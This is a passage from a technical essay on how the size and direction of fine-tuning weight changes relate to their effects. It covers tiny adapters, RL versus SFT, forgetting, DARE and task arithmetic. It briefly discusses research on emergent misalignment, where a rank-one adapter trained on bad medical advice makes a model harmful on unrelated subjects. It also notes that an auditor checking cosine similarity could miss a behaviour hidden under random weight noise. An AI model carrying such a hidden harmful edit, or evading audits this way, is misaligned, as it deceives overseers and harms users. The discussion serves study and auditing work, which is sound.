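| 90.9% | 0.1 points | 2% |

All three baselines could be correct for their own prompts. Part of the gain from a low baseline may come from learning the answer format, as in Sehanobish and Lovering's GSM8K results, which changes the model's behaviour but doesn't teach it to reason.

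Whether SFT helped also depends on the baseline. SFT with 13 parameters raised accuracy by seven points if the model started at 76%, but lowered it if the model started near 90%. Too few parameters could explain a lack of improvement, but a fall in accuracy would suggest that SFT was teaching the wrong thing, perhaps a style of solution that suited the model less well than its own.

The wider test results have the same problem. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the table for models trained on MATH, where AIME24 and AMC23 are small sets of competition problems:

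| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME24 | AMC23 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 78.0% | 16.7% | 60.0% | 54.6% |
| 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

By these figures, training 13 parameters achieves about two-thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 achieves 87%. But when Kulkarni and colleagues tested the untrained model on the same six benchmarks, it averaged 48.4% with sampling and 51.4% with greedy decoding. Changing the test set-up therefore raised the average by about as much as training 13 parameters did. Even a full LoRA adapter added only 2.9 points on MATH-500 in their set-up.

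These doubts apply to the size of the gain in this one model. Kulkarni and colleagues also trained only a few parameters in other models, tested those models the same way before and after training, and found that they improved.

### Finding the coefficients by search

The Bayesian optimisation that Kulkarni and colleagues used in place of GRPO, which they call LlMBO, needs no gradients. It tries out whole adapters and compares their scores:

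1. It picks a value for each coefficient and loads the resulting adapter.
2. The model answers 256 training problems once each, and the share it gets right is the adapter's score.
3. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the scores so far to predict the score of untried adapters, with an estimate of its own uncertainty.
4. The search picks the next adapter from a region around the best one found. The region grows after a run of improvements and shrinks after a run of failures.

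A run tries roughly 500 adapters. It takes about 30% of the computation of a GRPO run and no more memory than the model needs to generate answers.

Kulkarni and colleagues compared the two methods on base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from four families. With one, two and four coefficients, the search beat GRPO on sampled GSM8K accuracy by 0.6, 1.4 and 0.9 points on average. Most of this lead came from Qwen2.5-7B. With 256 coefficients, the search trailed GRPO on MATH-500 by an average of 4.7 points across two Qwen models, because 500 attempts cover that many dimensions only sparsely.

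Even an adapter with one coefficient can change the weights substantially. Kulkarni and colleagues limited each coefficient to the range GRPO could have reached, which is about −0.2 to 0.2 for a single coefficient. In the random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix used earlier, with a norm of 82, a coefficient of 0.2 would typically produce a relative change of about 1.3%. The best one-coefficient adapters for Qwen2.5-7B had coefficients about a fifth of the limit, which would produce a change of about 0.3% in this example. By comparison, the MLP weights in Verma's full fine-tune of a 14-billion-parameter model changed by about 0.1%.

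The search also moved the weights when there was nothing to gain. Each score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a standard error of about 3 points, so the best of 500 scores was partly luck. With four coefficients, the Gaussian process estimate of the chosen adapter's gain in accuracy on the training problems was 2.3 points, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 1.0 point. The chosen adapters were on average 45% of the way to the edge of the search range, compared with 11% for one coefficient. GRPO starts from zero, and the researchers estimate that it drifts to about 5% of the range when its gradients are pure noise. The norm of these adapters therefore depended partly on the search method, and the larger ones were no more useful.

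### How much information an adapter has to store

Morris and colleagues argue that RL works with tiny adapters because it gives the model less to store than SFT does. SFT trains the model to reproduce every token of an answer, including wording irrelevant to its correctness, and the data doesn't mark which parts are useful. RL also produces a lot of text, but only the reward indicates which answers to favour. Features that lead to correct answers repeatedly occur with high rewards, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

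Thinking Machines makes a similar argument in terms of bits. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, the update from one answer is

$$\nabla\log p(\text{answer}) \times \text{advantage},$$

where the advantage is how much better the answer scored than the average for its group. The gradient depends on the model and its answer, so all the information about what the reward favours comes through one number. If an answer is simply right or wrong, that number carries about one bit. This is an upper limit, since a model that never gets a reward learns nothing.

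In one of the company's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 MATH problems, which gives at most 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter for this model has 3 million parameters. Earlier research had estimated that a neural network can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter should have room for 6 million bits.

TinyLoRA's thirteen 16-bit parameters, by contrast, hold only 208 bits, while the GSM8K run by Morris and colleagues produced about 90,000 rewards. The adapter could have stored at most 0.2% of the information those rewards might have carried. SFT provides even more information than RL, but both provide far more than the adapter can hold, so the total number of bits can't explain why one method worked better than the other. The explanation has to be that RL separates a few useful bits from the noise, as in the signal-and-noise part of the argument.

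The SFT and RL runs also differed in more than the number of bits, because SFT used reference answers that the model hadn't written, while RL used the model's own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently. Training 13 parameters with SFT on correct answers the model wrote would be a fairer test, because it would remove the difference in style while still requiring the model to reproduce every token.

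### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

The capacity argument has better support for ordinary LoRA. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512, trying a range of learning rates for each rank. In RL on mathematics, even rank one matched full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, within the noise of the rewards. The team chose a Llama model for this test because Qwen's pretraining had included data meant to improve its mathematics. In larger experiments with Qwen3-8B, all the ranks followed nearly the same learning curve as full fine-tuning.

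Under SFT, rank mattered more. The researchers trained on two large datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. High-rank adapters improved at the same rate as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first, then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner they did. After that they kept learning more slowly rather than hitting a fixed limit.

Language models typically have a loss of about one bit per token on their training data, so memorising a dataset takes at most about one bit per token. If an adapter stores 2 bits per parameter, a rank-one adapter with 3 million parameters could memorise about 6 million tokens before running out of capacity. This rough estimate is conservative, because learning a general skill from the same data should take less capacity.

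*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 example answers or about 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. By the same estimate, a 20-million-parameter adapter could memorise 40 million tokens, one five-hundredth of the larger dataset. Thinking Machines cites the paper as evidence that LoRA does worse when the data exceed its capacity, and Morris and colleagues cite it for the finding that low-rank changes can reduce forgetting.

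An adapter's performance also depends on which layers it modifies and on the batch size used in training. In the Thinking Machines experiments, an attention-only adapter for Llama-3.1-8B with 250 million parameters did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 240 million. Adapting attention as well as the MLP didn't improve results further. With large batches, performance fell more for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help. The company attributes this to how the product of two matrices behaves during training.

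A fair comparison also needs separate learning rates. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, under both SFT and RL. Using the same rate for both would make one of them perform worse, and the gap could be mistaken for a difference in capacity.

### New abilities or existing ones

Like Donoway and colleagues, Morris and colleagues also suggest that training draws out what the model already knows. It may only have to change the model's style, for example by making it write longer solutions. This is consistent with the argument about bits, because a short instruction is enough if the recipient already knows how to carry it out. But if this explanation is right, tiny adapters should fail when a task requires knowledge or skills that the model lacks.

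The results for Qwen2.5-7B, the base version without instruction tuning, allow a partial test. Kulkarni and colleagues trained it with GRPO and measured both sampled and greedy accuracy:

| Trained parameters | GSM8K, sampled | GSM8K, greedy | MATH-500, sampled | MATH-500, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.9% | 88.0% | 43.5% | 64.0% |
| 1 | 69.2% | 87.6% | 48.3% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 71.8% | 86.7% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
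| 16 | 77.6% | 88.5% | 57.8% | 67.7% |
| 256 | 80.5% | 88.2% | 60.4% | 67.1% |

Training 256 parameters raised sampled accuracy on GSM8K by 15.6 points, but greedy accuracy hardly changed. Training seems to have helped mostly by making the model more reliably produce the kind of answer that was already most likely. Switching to greedy decoding, with no training, would have raised accuracy more, to 88.0%.

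Larger adapters may do more than make the model reproduce its original greedy answers more often. A rank-32 adapter with 81 million parameters raised sampled accuracy on MATH-500 to 72.0%, 8 points above the untrained model's greedy score, which that effect alone can't explain. The improvement could still come from abilities that greedy decoding failed to bring out, so it doesn't prove that the model learned something new.

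Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is the clearest case of a tiny adapter bringing out an ability the model already had. With greedy decoding, the untrained model often got stuck repeating text and scored 41.5% on GSM8K. The gradient-free search found two coefficients that raised the score by 27.3 points. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute part of the gain to stopping the repetition, which an adapter can do by changing a single direction. GRPO, which can't train on greedy answers directly, gained only 3.0 points with the same number of parameters.

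Other model families improved much less. With up to four parameters, GRPO raised the sampled accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by no more than 1.9 points on any test. A lack of training signal could be part of the reason. These models solved only 1% to 3% of the training problems, so in at least 90% of cases all four answers to a problem got the same reward, which gives GRPO no gradient. But the search method doesn't compare answers within a group, and it found little improvement either. This suggests that few of the changes these adapters could make were useful.

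A tiny adapter can't always bring out an ability the model already has, though. Before adapter training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.9% on GSM8K with greedy decoding but only 14.5% with sampling, so it could evidently solve many more problems than it did when sampled. Training sixteen parameters raised the sampled score by only 2.8 points, because the frozen directions did not give training a way to make the model solve those problems consistently.

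Morris and colleagues found a similar difference between model families. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and larger Qwen models needed fewer than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. All these experiments used mathematics, so they can't show how many parameters a model would need to learn an unfamiliar subject.

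### Why a rank-one edit can have broad effects

An adapter trained on one subject can change behaviour on many others. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmful answers about one narrow subject, such as bad medical advice. A single rank-one adapter was enough to make Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too.

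The formula for a rank-one correction shows how this can happen. Suppose $b$ is a direction that makes answers more harmful, and the input on medical questions is $m + s$. The part $m$ appears in every question and has length 10, while $s$ appears only in medical questions, has length 2 and is perpendicular to $m$. Training must produce an $a$ with $a\cdot(m+s) = 1$.

| Adapter | Length of $a$ | Effect on medical questions | Effect on other questions |
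|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest that works, $a = (m+s)/104$ | 0.098 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Medical questions only, $a = s/4$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

If $b$ has length 1, these lengths are also the Frobenius norms of the two edits. The narrow edit needs about five times the norm because it can't use the large part of the input that all questions share. At a norm of 0.098, it would produce only a fifth of the intended effect. Gradient descent starting from no change finds the smallest solution in a linear problem like this one, so it would learn the broad edit unless something in the training discouraged it. ROME instead makes a larger weight change to get a smaller side effect.

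Soligo, Turner and colleagues later trained narrow versions of such edits by penalising KL divergence from the original model on other subjects. For a given norm, the broad solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one, as in the example.

Norm can therefore help explain why training tends to produce a broad solution, but it can't show how broad a finished edit is. The broad edit in the example has the smaller norm, and doubling $a$ in either edit would double its norm without changing which questions it affects. The norm also doesn't explain why one direction affects harmful answers on so many subjects, which depends on what the model learned in pretraining and how the later layers use the direction.

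## Does the magnitude of a change predict its effect?

Two edits with the same norm can have very different effects, but the norm could still be a useful warning sign if larger weight changes usually did more damage. Testing this requires measuring both the weight change and the damage in each of many edited models.

### A direct test on forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues ran such a test for one side effect, forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty. Across dozens of models with different training settings, GRPO improved accuracy on the new task with almost no loss on unrelated benchmarks. SFT reached similar accuracy but weakened the model's earlier abilities, most sharply in the maths runs.

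The researchers needed many more runs than they could do with language models to find out what predicts forgetting, so they built a toy version of the problem. They first trained a small three-layer network to sort pictures of clothes and to tell odd digits from even ones, using 500 images for each task. Any digit label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could call a 4 a 0 or an 8. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how far its accuracy on clothes fell. They used five training methods and 15 learning rates, and saved checkpoints along the way, which gave them about 500 models per method.

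Because each digit has more than one correct label, the digit task has many perfect solutions, some much further from the original network than others. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another, the "oracle" version, drew its labels from the correct distribution closest to the network's original probabilities.

For each possible predictor, the researchers fitted a quadratic curve to the amount of forgetting. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

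| Predictor, in the toy network | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Fisher-weighted distance between the weights | 0.58 |
| Straight-line distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| L1 norm of the weight change | 0.34 |

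In the language models, forward KL had an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues don't report $R^2$ for the weight norms in those models, so they establish the gap in $R^2$ between KL and the norms only for the toy network.

The norms were still useful predictors, since an $R^2$ of 0.58 corresponds to a correlation of 0.76 between the fitted curve and the data. But some models changed a lot without forgetting, and others forgot after small changes. The fits also pool all the training methods. When the researchers plotted forgetting against the change in activations, each training objective had its own curve. If the same is true of weight norms, they would predict forgetting better within one method than across several.

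The Fisher-weighted distance did worse than one might expect. The researchers computed the Fisher matrix on the old task's inputs, so for small changes the squared distance should approximate the KL on that task. But their highest learning rate was more than 300 times the lowest, and the runs with the highest rates probably moved the weights too far for the approximation to hold.

Two other experiments suggest that KL reflects more than how long or how hard a model was trained. SFT on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than RL, and SFT on answers from an RL-trained network had the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as RL. The answers a model learned therefore mattered more than the training algorithm.

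### Objections to measuring KL on the new task

Luo and colleagues argue that this KL is measured on the wrong inputs, those of the new task. An edit that changed answers only on French text would have a KL of zero on English maths problems, however much worse the model had become at French. They accept that KL on the new task can stand in for KL on old tasks when the two kinds of input are similar enough, so their objection is compatible with the result in the toy network. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task partly for convenience, since nobody can list everything a language model could do before the edit.

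Luo and colleagues also doubt that RL protects old abilities as well as earlier studies suggest. Some of those studies tested vision-language models on datasets released years before the models, so the models may have seen the data in pretraining. Luo and colleagues assembled five recent tasks, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts, that were less familiar to Qwen3-VL-4B. When they trained models on these tasks one after another, RL caused substantial forgetting. GRPO's KL penalty didn't prevent the forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn.

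In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. Models trained with RL forgot less than those trained with SFT in all of these settings. Removing the KL penalty again left the balance between gain and forgetting almost unchanged, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

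One result from Chen and colleagues fits poorly with the theory behind the KL finding. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling answers from a model and discarding the wrong ones leaves the distribution with the smallest reverse KL from the original of any that is always right. Training on such answers should therefore cause little forgetting. But when Chen and colleagues trained models on the models' own correct answers, they found much more forgetting than with RL for a similar gain. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch substantially reduced the forgetting.

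The two findings can both be true. A finite set of answers is a sample from the ideal distribution, and a model that trains on it for two epochs may overfit to the sample's random quirks. The trained model's KL from the original model could then be large even though the original model generated the training data. Checking this would require measuring the trained models' KL as well as identifying the source of their data.

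### Why a small update can still spill over

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that keeping the weight change small isn't enough to limit an edit's side effects. Many people try to limit them this way, using a low learning rate, early stopping or a penalty on distance from the original weights. The paper defines spillover as half the mean squared change in a model's outputs on inputs the edit was not meant to affect.

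A model with two weights shows that the size of a weight change doesn't determine its effect. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and an editor wants to raise the output by 1 on the input (2, 1). Gradient descent changes the weights by (0.4, 0.2), a distance of 0.45. This also raises the output on (1, 2) by 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, but doesn't change it on (1, −2). If all the inputs were ten times larger, the weights would only have to change by (0.04, 0.02), a tenth of the distance, to raise the output by 1 on (20, 10), and the output on (10, 20) would still rise by 0.8.

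In a larger model, gradients play the part of these inputs. Each training example has a gradient, the direction in weight space that changes the model's output on that example fastest, and an update from a few examples stays close to the space that their gradients span. For every direction in this space, one can ask how strongly a small step would change outputs on the other inputs. Let $\gamma^2$ be the smallest mean squared change for a step of length one, to first order. The theorem gives

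$$\text{spillover} \ge c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r\rVert}{\sigma}\right)^2,$$

where $\lVert r\rVert$ is how far the outputs on the training examples had to move, $\sigma$ is the most that a step of length one can move them, and $c$ is a constant. The norm of the weight change doesn't appear. The proof actually requires the change to be small, because it relies on the model behaving almost linearly around its starting point.

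The guarantee is also limited to training with a squared-error loss. Because $\gamma$ describes the least sensitive direction in the space, the bound weakens as the number of training examples grows. If $\gamma$ is zero, spillover may be zero, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on small synthetic models, the largest of which had one attention layer and an MLP. They fine-tuned each model on one group of inputs and measured spillover on another, varying how much the two groups overlapped. Spillover rose with the overlap. Penalizing distance from the original weights made the attention model's weights move much less, but large overlap still produced large spillover.

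They also made the second group more widely spread than the first and found that spillover could increase with distance between the groups. Distant inputs are therefore not necessarily safe, but part of the increase comes from the wider spread alone. In a linear model, if the weight change stays the same, multiplying the variance of the inputs by 80 also multiplies the mean squared output change by 80. They did not test language models, and they describe their explanation of broad misalignment after narrow training as plausible rather than confirmed.

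### Dropping most of a weight change

Many large distortions of a weight change do not alter a model's behaviour, so magnitude does not determine effect. A method called DARE (drop and rescale) takes a fine-tuned model, resets a random share $p$ of the weights to their pre-fine-tuning values, and multiplies the remaining changes by $1/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.9$, one change in ten remains, at ten times its original size.

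The rescaling preserves the average output. Each change has a probability of $1-p$ of surviving, so its expected value is

$$(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{1-p}\,\delta_{ij} + p\cdot 0 = \delta_{ij}.$$

The average of $\Delta W x$ over many random selections is therefore the same as before, but dropping 90% of the changes this way multiplies the Frobenius norm of $\Delta W$ by about $1/\sqrt{0.1}$, or 3.2. A model can thus behave much as before even though its weights are about three times as far from the original.

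But anyone who uses DARE drops the weights only once, so a correct average doesn't guarantee a correct output. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DARE the Extreme*, analysed the error in a single draw. An output of the layer changes by $\sum_j c_j$, where $c_j = \delta_{ij}x_j$ is the contribution of input $j$. The error from dropping has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2}.$$

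Suppose there are 4,096 inputs with contributions of equal size $c$. If they all have the same sign, the intended change is $4{,}096c$, and dropping 90% of them causes an error of about $192c$, or 5%. If their signs are random, the intended change is typically about $64c$, so the same error is three times the intended change. DARE therefore works well when many small weight changes add up to one effect, as we would expect them to after training has pushed them all towards the same goal.

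The error grows quickly as $p$ approaches one. Deng and colleagues measured the GSM8K accuracy of four models trained on maths. They also tried a smaller rescaling factor, chosen with a validation set.

| Model | Nothing dropped | 95% dropped | 99% dropped | 99% dropped, smaller factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-7B | 65.5% | 58.2% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Abel-7B | 58.3% | 37.3% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
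| WizardMath-7B | 54.9% | 47.1% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| MetaMath-Qwen2-0.5B | 42.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.2% |

A smaller factor weakens the intended change, but it also reduces the noise. In BERT, an older and smaller language model, the best factor for classifying film reviews was about 30 instead of 100. On average, this kept only 30% of the intended change, but accuracy rose from 51.0%, close to guessing, to 85.6%. Accuracy before dropping was 90.3%. Output change was a good guide to accuracy, since the researchers could find a good factor without labelled data by choosing the one that changed the last layer's outputs least on a single batch of text.

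The size of the original weight change matters too. MetaMath-llema-7B was trained on much more data, and its weights moved by 0.017 on average, which is comparable to the size of the weights in the earlier examples. Its accuracy was 64.5%. Randomly dropping 10% of the changes lowered it to 51.0%, and dropping 30% lowered it to zero. Resetting the 30% of weights that had changed least, without rescaling, left accuracy at 61.0%. Random dropping creates noise in proportion to the weight change, so with an update this large it adds enough noise to reduce accuracy sharply.

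Deng and colleagues confirmed the connection by training BERT with a penalty on the distance from its original weights. The resulting model scored 89.9% on film reviews, and 88.2% after they dropped 99% of its weight changes.

### Altering values and signs

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Editability of Delta Parameters in Post-Trained Models*, asked which features of a weight change are necessary to the model. They generalised DARE by multiplying a random share $p$ of the changes by any number $k$, then multiplying the rest by $(1-kp)/(1-p)$ to preserve the average output. Setting $k = 0$ gives DARE, and setting $k = -1$ reverses the sign of the selected changes.

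They summarise the severity of a distortion as its editing intensity,

$$I = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-k)^2.$$

$I$ is the expected squared norm of the distortion divided by the squared norm of the original weight change. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on GSM8K barely fell as long as $I$ was at most 2. The norm of the distortion can therefore be about 1.4 ($\sqrt{2}$) times that of the weight change from post-training, with almost no effect on the score.

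The next table compares distorted weight changes with the original. Norms are relative to the original's, which are set to 1. The last numerical column gives the component along the original change, which is how much of the original remains without the random part.

| Distortion | L1 norm | Frobenius norm | Cosine with the original | Component along the original | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
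| Drop two-thirds, triple the rest | 1 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 1 | Almost unchanged |
| Reverse a third, double the rest | 1.67 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 1 | Almost unchanged |
| Reverse 60%, quadruple the rest | 2.2 | 2.65 | 0.38 | 1 | Still reasonable |
| Triple every change | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Clearly lower |

The third and fourth rows have similar Frobenius norms but different effects. Reversing signs moves the weights a long way in random directions, and most of the effects cancel out, whereas tripling every change moves the weights three times as far in the direction that affects behaviour.

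Tang and colleagues conclude that the average size of the changes is the most important feature. The sign reversals don't fit this conclusion, since they raised the average size to 2.2 times the original in the third row. The component along the original change accounts for these results and for those from varying the average size directly, where the researchers kept every sign, so the component rose and fell with the average size.

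It also fits most of their other experiments. Shuffling the sizes among positions while keeping the signs gradually lowered accuracy on GSM8K but had almost no effect on multiple-choice science questions. If the changes follow a bell curve, a complete shuffle leaves a component of about 0.64 along the original change, which is enough to keep much of the effect. Raising each size to the power 0.5 or 1.5 and then restoring the average changed GSM8K accuracy from 75.5% to 74.7% and 75.4%, respectively. Larger models, including Llama-3-70B, tolerated similar distortions.

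However, no single limit on editing intensity holds for every model. Dropping 30% of the weight changes has an intensity of only 0.43, but it ruined MetaMath-llema-7B. Intensity measures the distortion relative to the weight change, so it doesn't show whether both are large relative to the weights.

### Updates that add no knowledge

Dropping changes at random does not show whether the largest changes have the most effect. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, of 7 to 70 billion parameters, to answer factual questions from memory. They then restored weights to their original values, starting with those that had changed most. They could undo up to 90% of the update without harming accuracy, and in some cases accuracy improved by more than 10%.

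The result seems to contradict the one for MetaMath-llema-7B, where keeping the largest changes worked best, but the tasks were different. The Llama models had learned most of the facts in pretraining, so fine-tuning mainly had to teach them how to answer, and many of its other effects could be harmful. MetaMath-llema-7B had trained on a large body of mathematical text, and its base model had no comparable ability that undoing the changes could restore.

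More training could make the Llama models worse. Accuracy peaked after 240 training questions (30 optimiser steps), and after 1,920 questions (240 steps) Llama-3-8B scored up to 13.7 points lower. The choice of questions also mattered. In two runs with the same learning rate and number of steps, accuracy was 45.5% after training on 1,920 questions that the original model had never answered correctly, and 57.5% after training on 1,920 that it had answered correctly between a quarter and half of the time.

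Ye and colleagues also measured KL divergence from the original model. As they added training questions, the divergence fell at first, then rose sharply as accuracy dropped. More training can therefore bring a model's outputs closer to the original's at first, so the number of steps is a poor substitute for measuring the outputs.

### Direction as a rival to magnitude

A weight change and its exact reverse have the same norm but push the model's behaviour in opposite directions. KL divergence doesn't distinguish them either. In the yes/no model from earlier, raising the score by 0.1 gives the same KL divergence as lowering it by 0.1, although raising it makes "yes" more likely and lowering it makes "yes" less likely.

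People who merge models use the direction of weight changes when they combine the changes from several models that started from the same original. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2023) popularised the approach. Adding a fine-tune's weight change can give a model what the fine-tune learned, and subtracting it can weaken the learned behaviour.

How well two changes combine depends on the angle between them:

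$$\lVert \Delta_1+\Delta_2\rVert^2 = \lVert\Delta_1\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta_2\rVert^2+2\langle\Delta_1,\Delta_2\rangle.$$

If two weight changes each have a norm of 1 and are perpendicular, their sum has a norm of 1.41, and its component along each change is still 1. If their cosine similarity is −0.9, the sum has a norm of 0.45, and its component along each change is only 0.1. Some merging methods therefore find weights that two fine-tunes change in opposite directions and resolve these conflicts before adding the changes.

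An auditor can use cosine similarity to compare an unknown weight change with one from a model trained to show a known behaviour. Two random directions in a space of 6.48 billion weights have a typical cosine of about 0.00001, so even a similarity of 0.01 is far above chance. Such a similarity may still not reflect a shared behaviour, because fine-tunes of the same base model may share directions simply from using the same prompt format or optimiser. This is why the method of Bao and colleagues needed harmless reference adapters as well as harmful ones.

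A high cosine between two weight changes is better evidence that their effects are similar than a low cosine is that their effects differ. Dropping 90% of a weight change and rescaling the rest reduces its cosine with the original to 0.32, although the behaviour may be almost the same. The inner product doesn't fall, because the norm rises by the same factor as the cosine drops. An auditor who looks only at cosines could therefore underestimate a behaviour that someone has hidden under random noise.

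Direction also helps to explain the KL results. In the toy network, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the direction in weight space that would increase the error on clothes fastest, then compared it with each training step. The steps that changed KL on the digits most also tended to point more in this direction.

Singular vectors make it possible to read a direction without a reference model. An auditor can apply the singular value decomposition, which LoRA-XS uses on the original matrix, to the weight change:

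$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

The change responds most strongly to inputs along the first input vector, $v_1$, and responds to them by adding a vector along $u_1$ to the layer's output. An auditor can search ordinary text for tokens whose activations align with $v_1$. If the layer writes to the residual stream, the auditor can also multiply $u_1$ by the model's output weights to see which tokens that direction makes more likely.

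These vectors survive distortion surprisingly well. For example, the dense rank-one change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix from the section on norms has a Frobenius norm of 1. Dropping 90% of its entries and rescaling the rest adds noise with a Frobenius norm of about 3, but this noise is spread over thousands of directions, so its spectral norm is only about 0.09. The original direction has a singular value of 1 and is still easy to distinguish from the noise. If the change had been spread over many directions with singular values of 0.03 or less, the noise would have hidden all of them.

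The leading vector is not necessarily the most important one for behaviour, because the effect of any weight change also depends on the inputs the layer actually receives and on the later layers. Measuring the vector's effect requires adding or removing that direction and running the model.

### When magnitude does help

Magnitude is most informative when everything else about an edit stays the same. If only the scale of a weight change varies, KL grows with the square of the norm as long as the change is small, so one measurement of the model's outputs is enough to predict the KL at other small scales.

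However, a larger norm doesn't mean a larger benefit. When Tang and colleagues scaled weight changes from 0.1 to 3 times their original size, performance was best at the original size. Smaller changes gave the model too little of the new behaviour, and larger ones damaged other computations. Koltcov and colleagues saw the same kind of damage when they strengthened a successful hand edit by 50%.

Luo and colleagues use the magnitude of weight changes to decide which weights a model should protect when it learns its next task. They argue that weights with high Fisher information receive larger gradients and so change more during training. Their method keeps a list of the weights that changed most on earlier tasks and penalises further changes to them. It reduced forgetting in their experiments without needing the old training data.

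The argument holds for plain gradient updates but is doubtful for Adam, whose steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient. In Sehanobish and Lovering's experiments, the adapter entries with the highest Fisher scores moved only a little further than random ones. A list of the weights that moved most could still be useful, even if it doesn't reliably identify the most sensitive ones.

Varying the learning rate gives a less exact version of the same comparison, because it can change the direction of the update as well as its length. When Chen and colleagues trained models on their own correct answers, a learning rate of 0.0001 produced high accuracy on the target task and severe forgetting. A rate of 0.00001 caused less forgetting, but the models didn't reach the same accuracy even with more epochs.

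## Comparing edits of different scope on equal terms

Suppose one edit raises the rate of a wanted behaviour from zero to 80% and lowers the score on a general-knowledge test by two points, while another raises the rate to 40% and lowers the score by one point. The second edit has a smaller side effect, but it also has only half the intended effect. To compare them fairly, we have to make them equal in one respect and then look at how they differ in the others.

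### What to fix and what to match

A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Start every edit from the same original model, and run all versions with the same software, number format and decoding settings.
2. Before editing, choose prompts on which the behaviour should change and prompts on which it shouldn't. Set aside some of each for the final test.
3. Pick one quantity to match (target effect, norm or parameter count) and adjust the edits until they agree on it.
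4. Measure everything else and report it, including the quantities that turn out to be unflattering.

Matching edits on target effect shows what side effects accompany a given change in behaviour. Without this match, the weakest edit tends to look the cleanest, because an edit that does nothing has no side effects. Two of the edits that Sehanobish and Lovering made to Qwen2.5-3B happen to be nearly matched. After training on GSM8K, the model with 10,000 chosen adapter entries scored within 1.3 points of the one with a full adapter. On 40 competition problems from outside the training set, 20% of the original model's sampled answers were correct, compared with 32.5% for the chosen entries and 10% for the full adapter. As on MATH-500, the full adapter caused no such drop in the 7-billion-parameter model.

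Comparing edits of equal norm, as Koltcov and colleagues did with random edits, tests whether the direction and location of a change matter. One can also match edits by how much they change the activations. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) took the average direction of a trained adapter's output and added it to the activations as a fixed vector, scaled to the adapter's average output along that direction. In early layers, the vector did as well as the adapter on the task, which required the model to use something its training examples had only implied. But the vector's results varied more, and it generalised less well. Since the average strength was the same, the gap probably comes from what the fixed vector leaves out, such as how the adapter's output varies between tokens.

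Matching edits on parameter count shows which kind works best for a fixed amount of storage. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) compared fixed vectors with a LoRA of the same size in image and video generators and detected no advantage for the LoRA. Edits matched this way can still differ greatly in strength, so the comparison reveals little about their side effects.

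### Strength curves

The easiest way to match two edits on target effect is to multiply each weight change by a factor $m$, raise $m$ from zero in steps, and plot the side effect against the target effect at each step. Each edit's curve starts at the origin, where the model is unedited. At any given target effect, the edit with the lower curve has the smaller side effect.

For small edits, the log-odds of the target behaviour shift in proportion to $m$, while KL divergence on other prompts grows with $m^2$. If the full edit shifts the log-odds by $a$ and causes a KL of $b$, then reaching a shift of $s$ costs

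$$b\left(\frac{s}{a}\right)^2.$$

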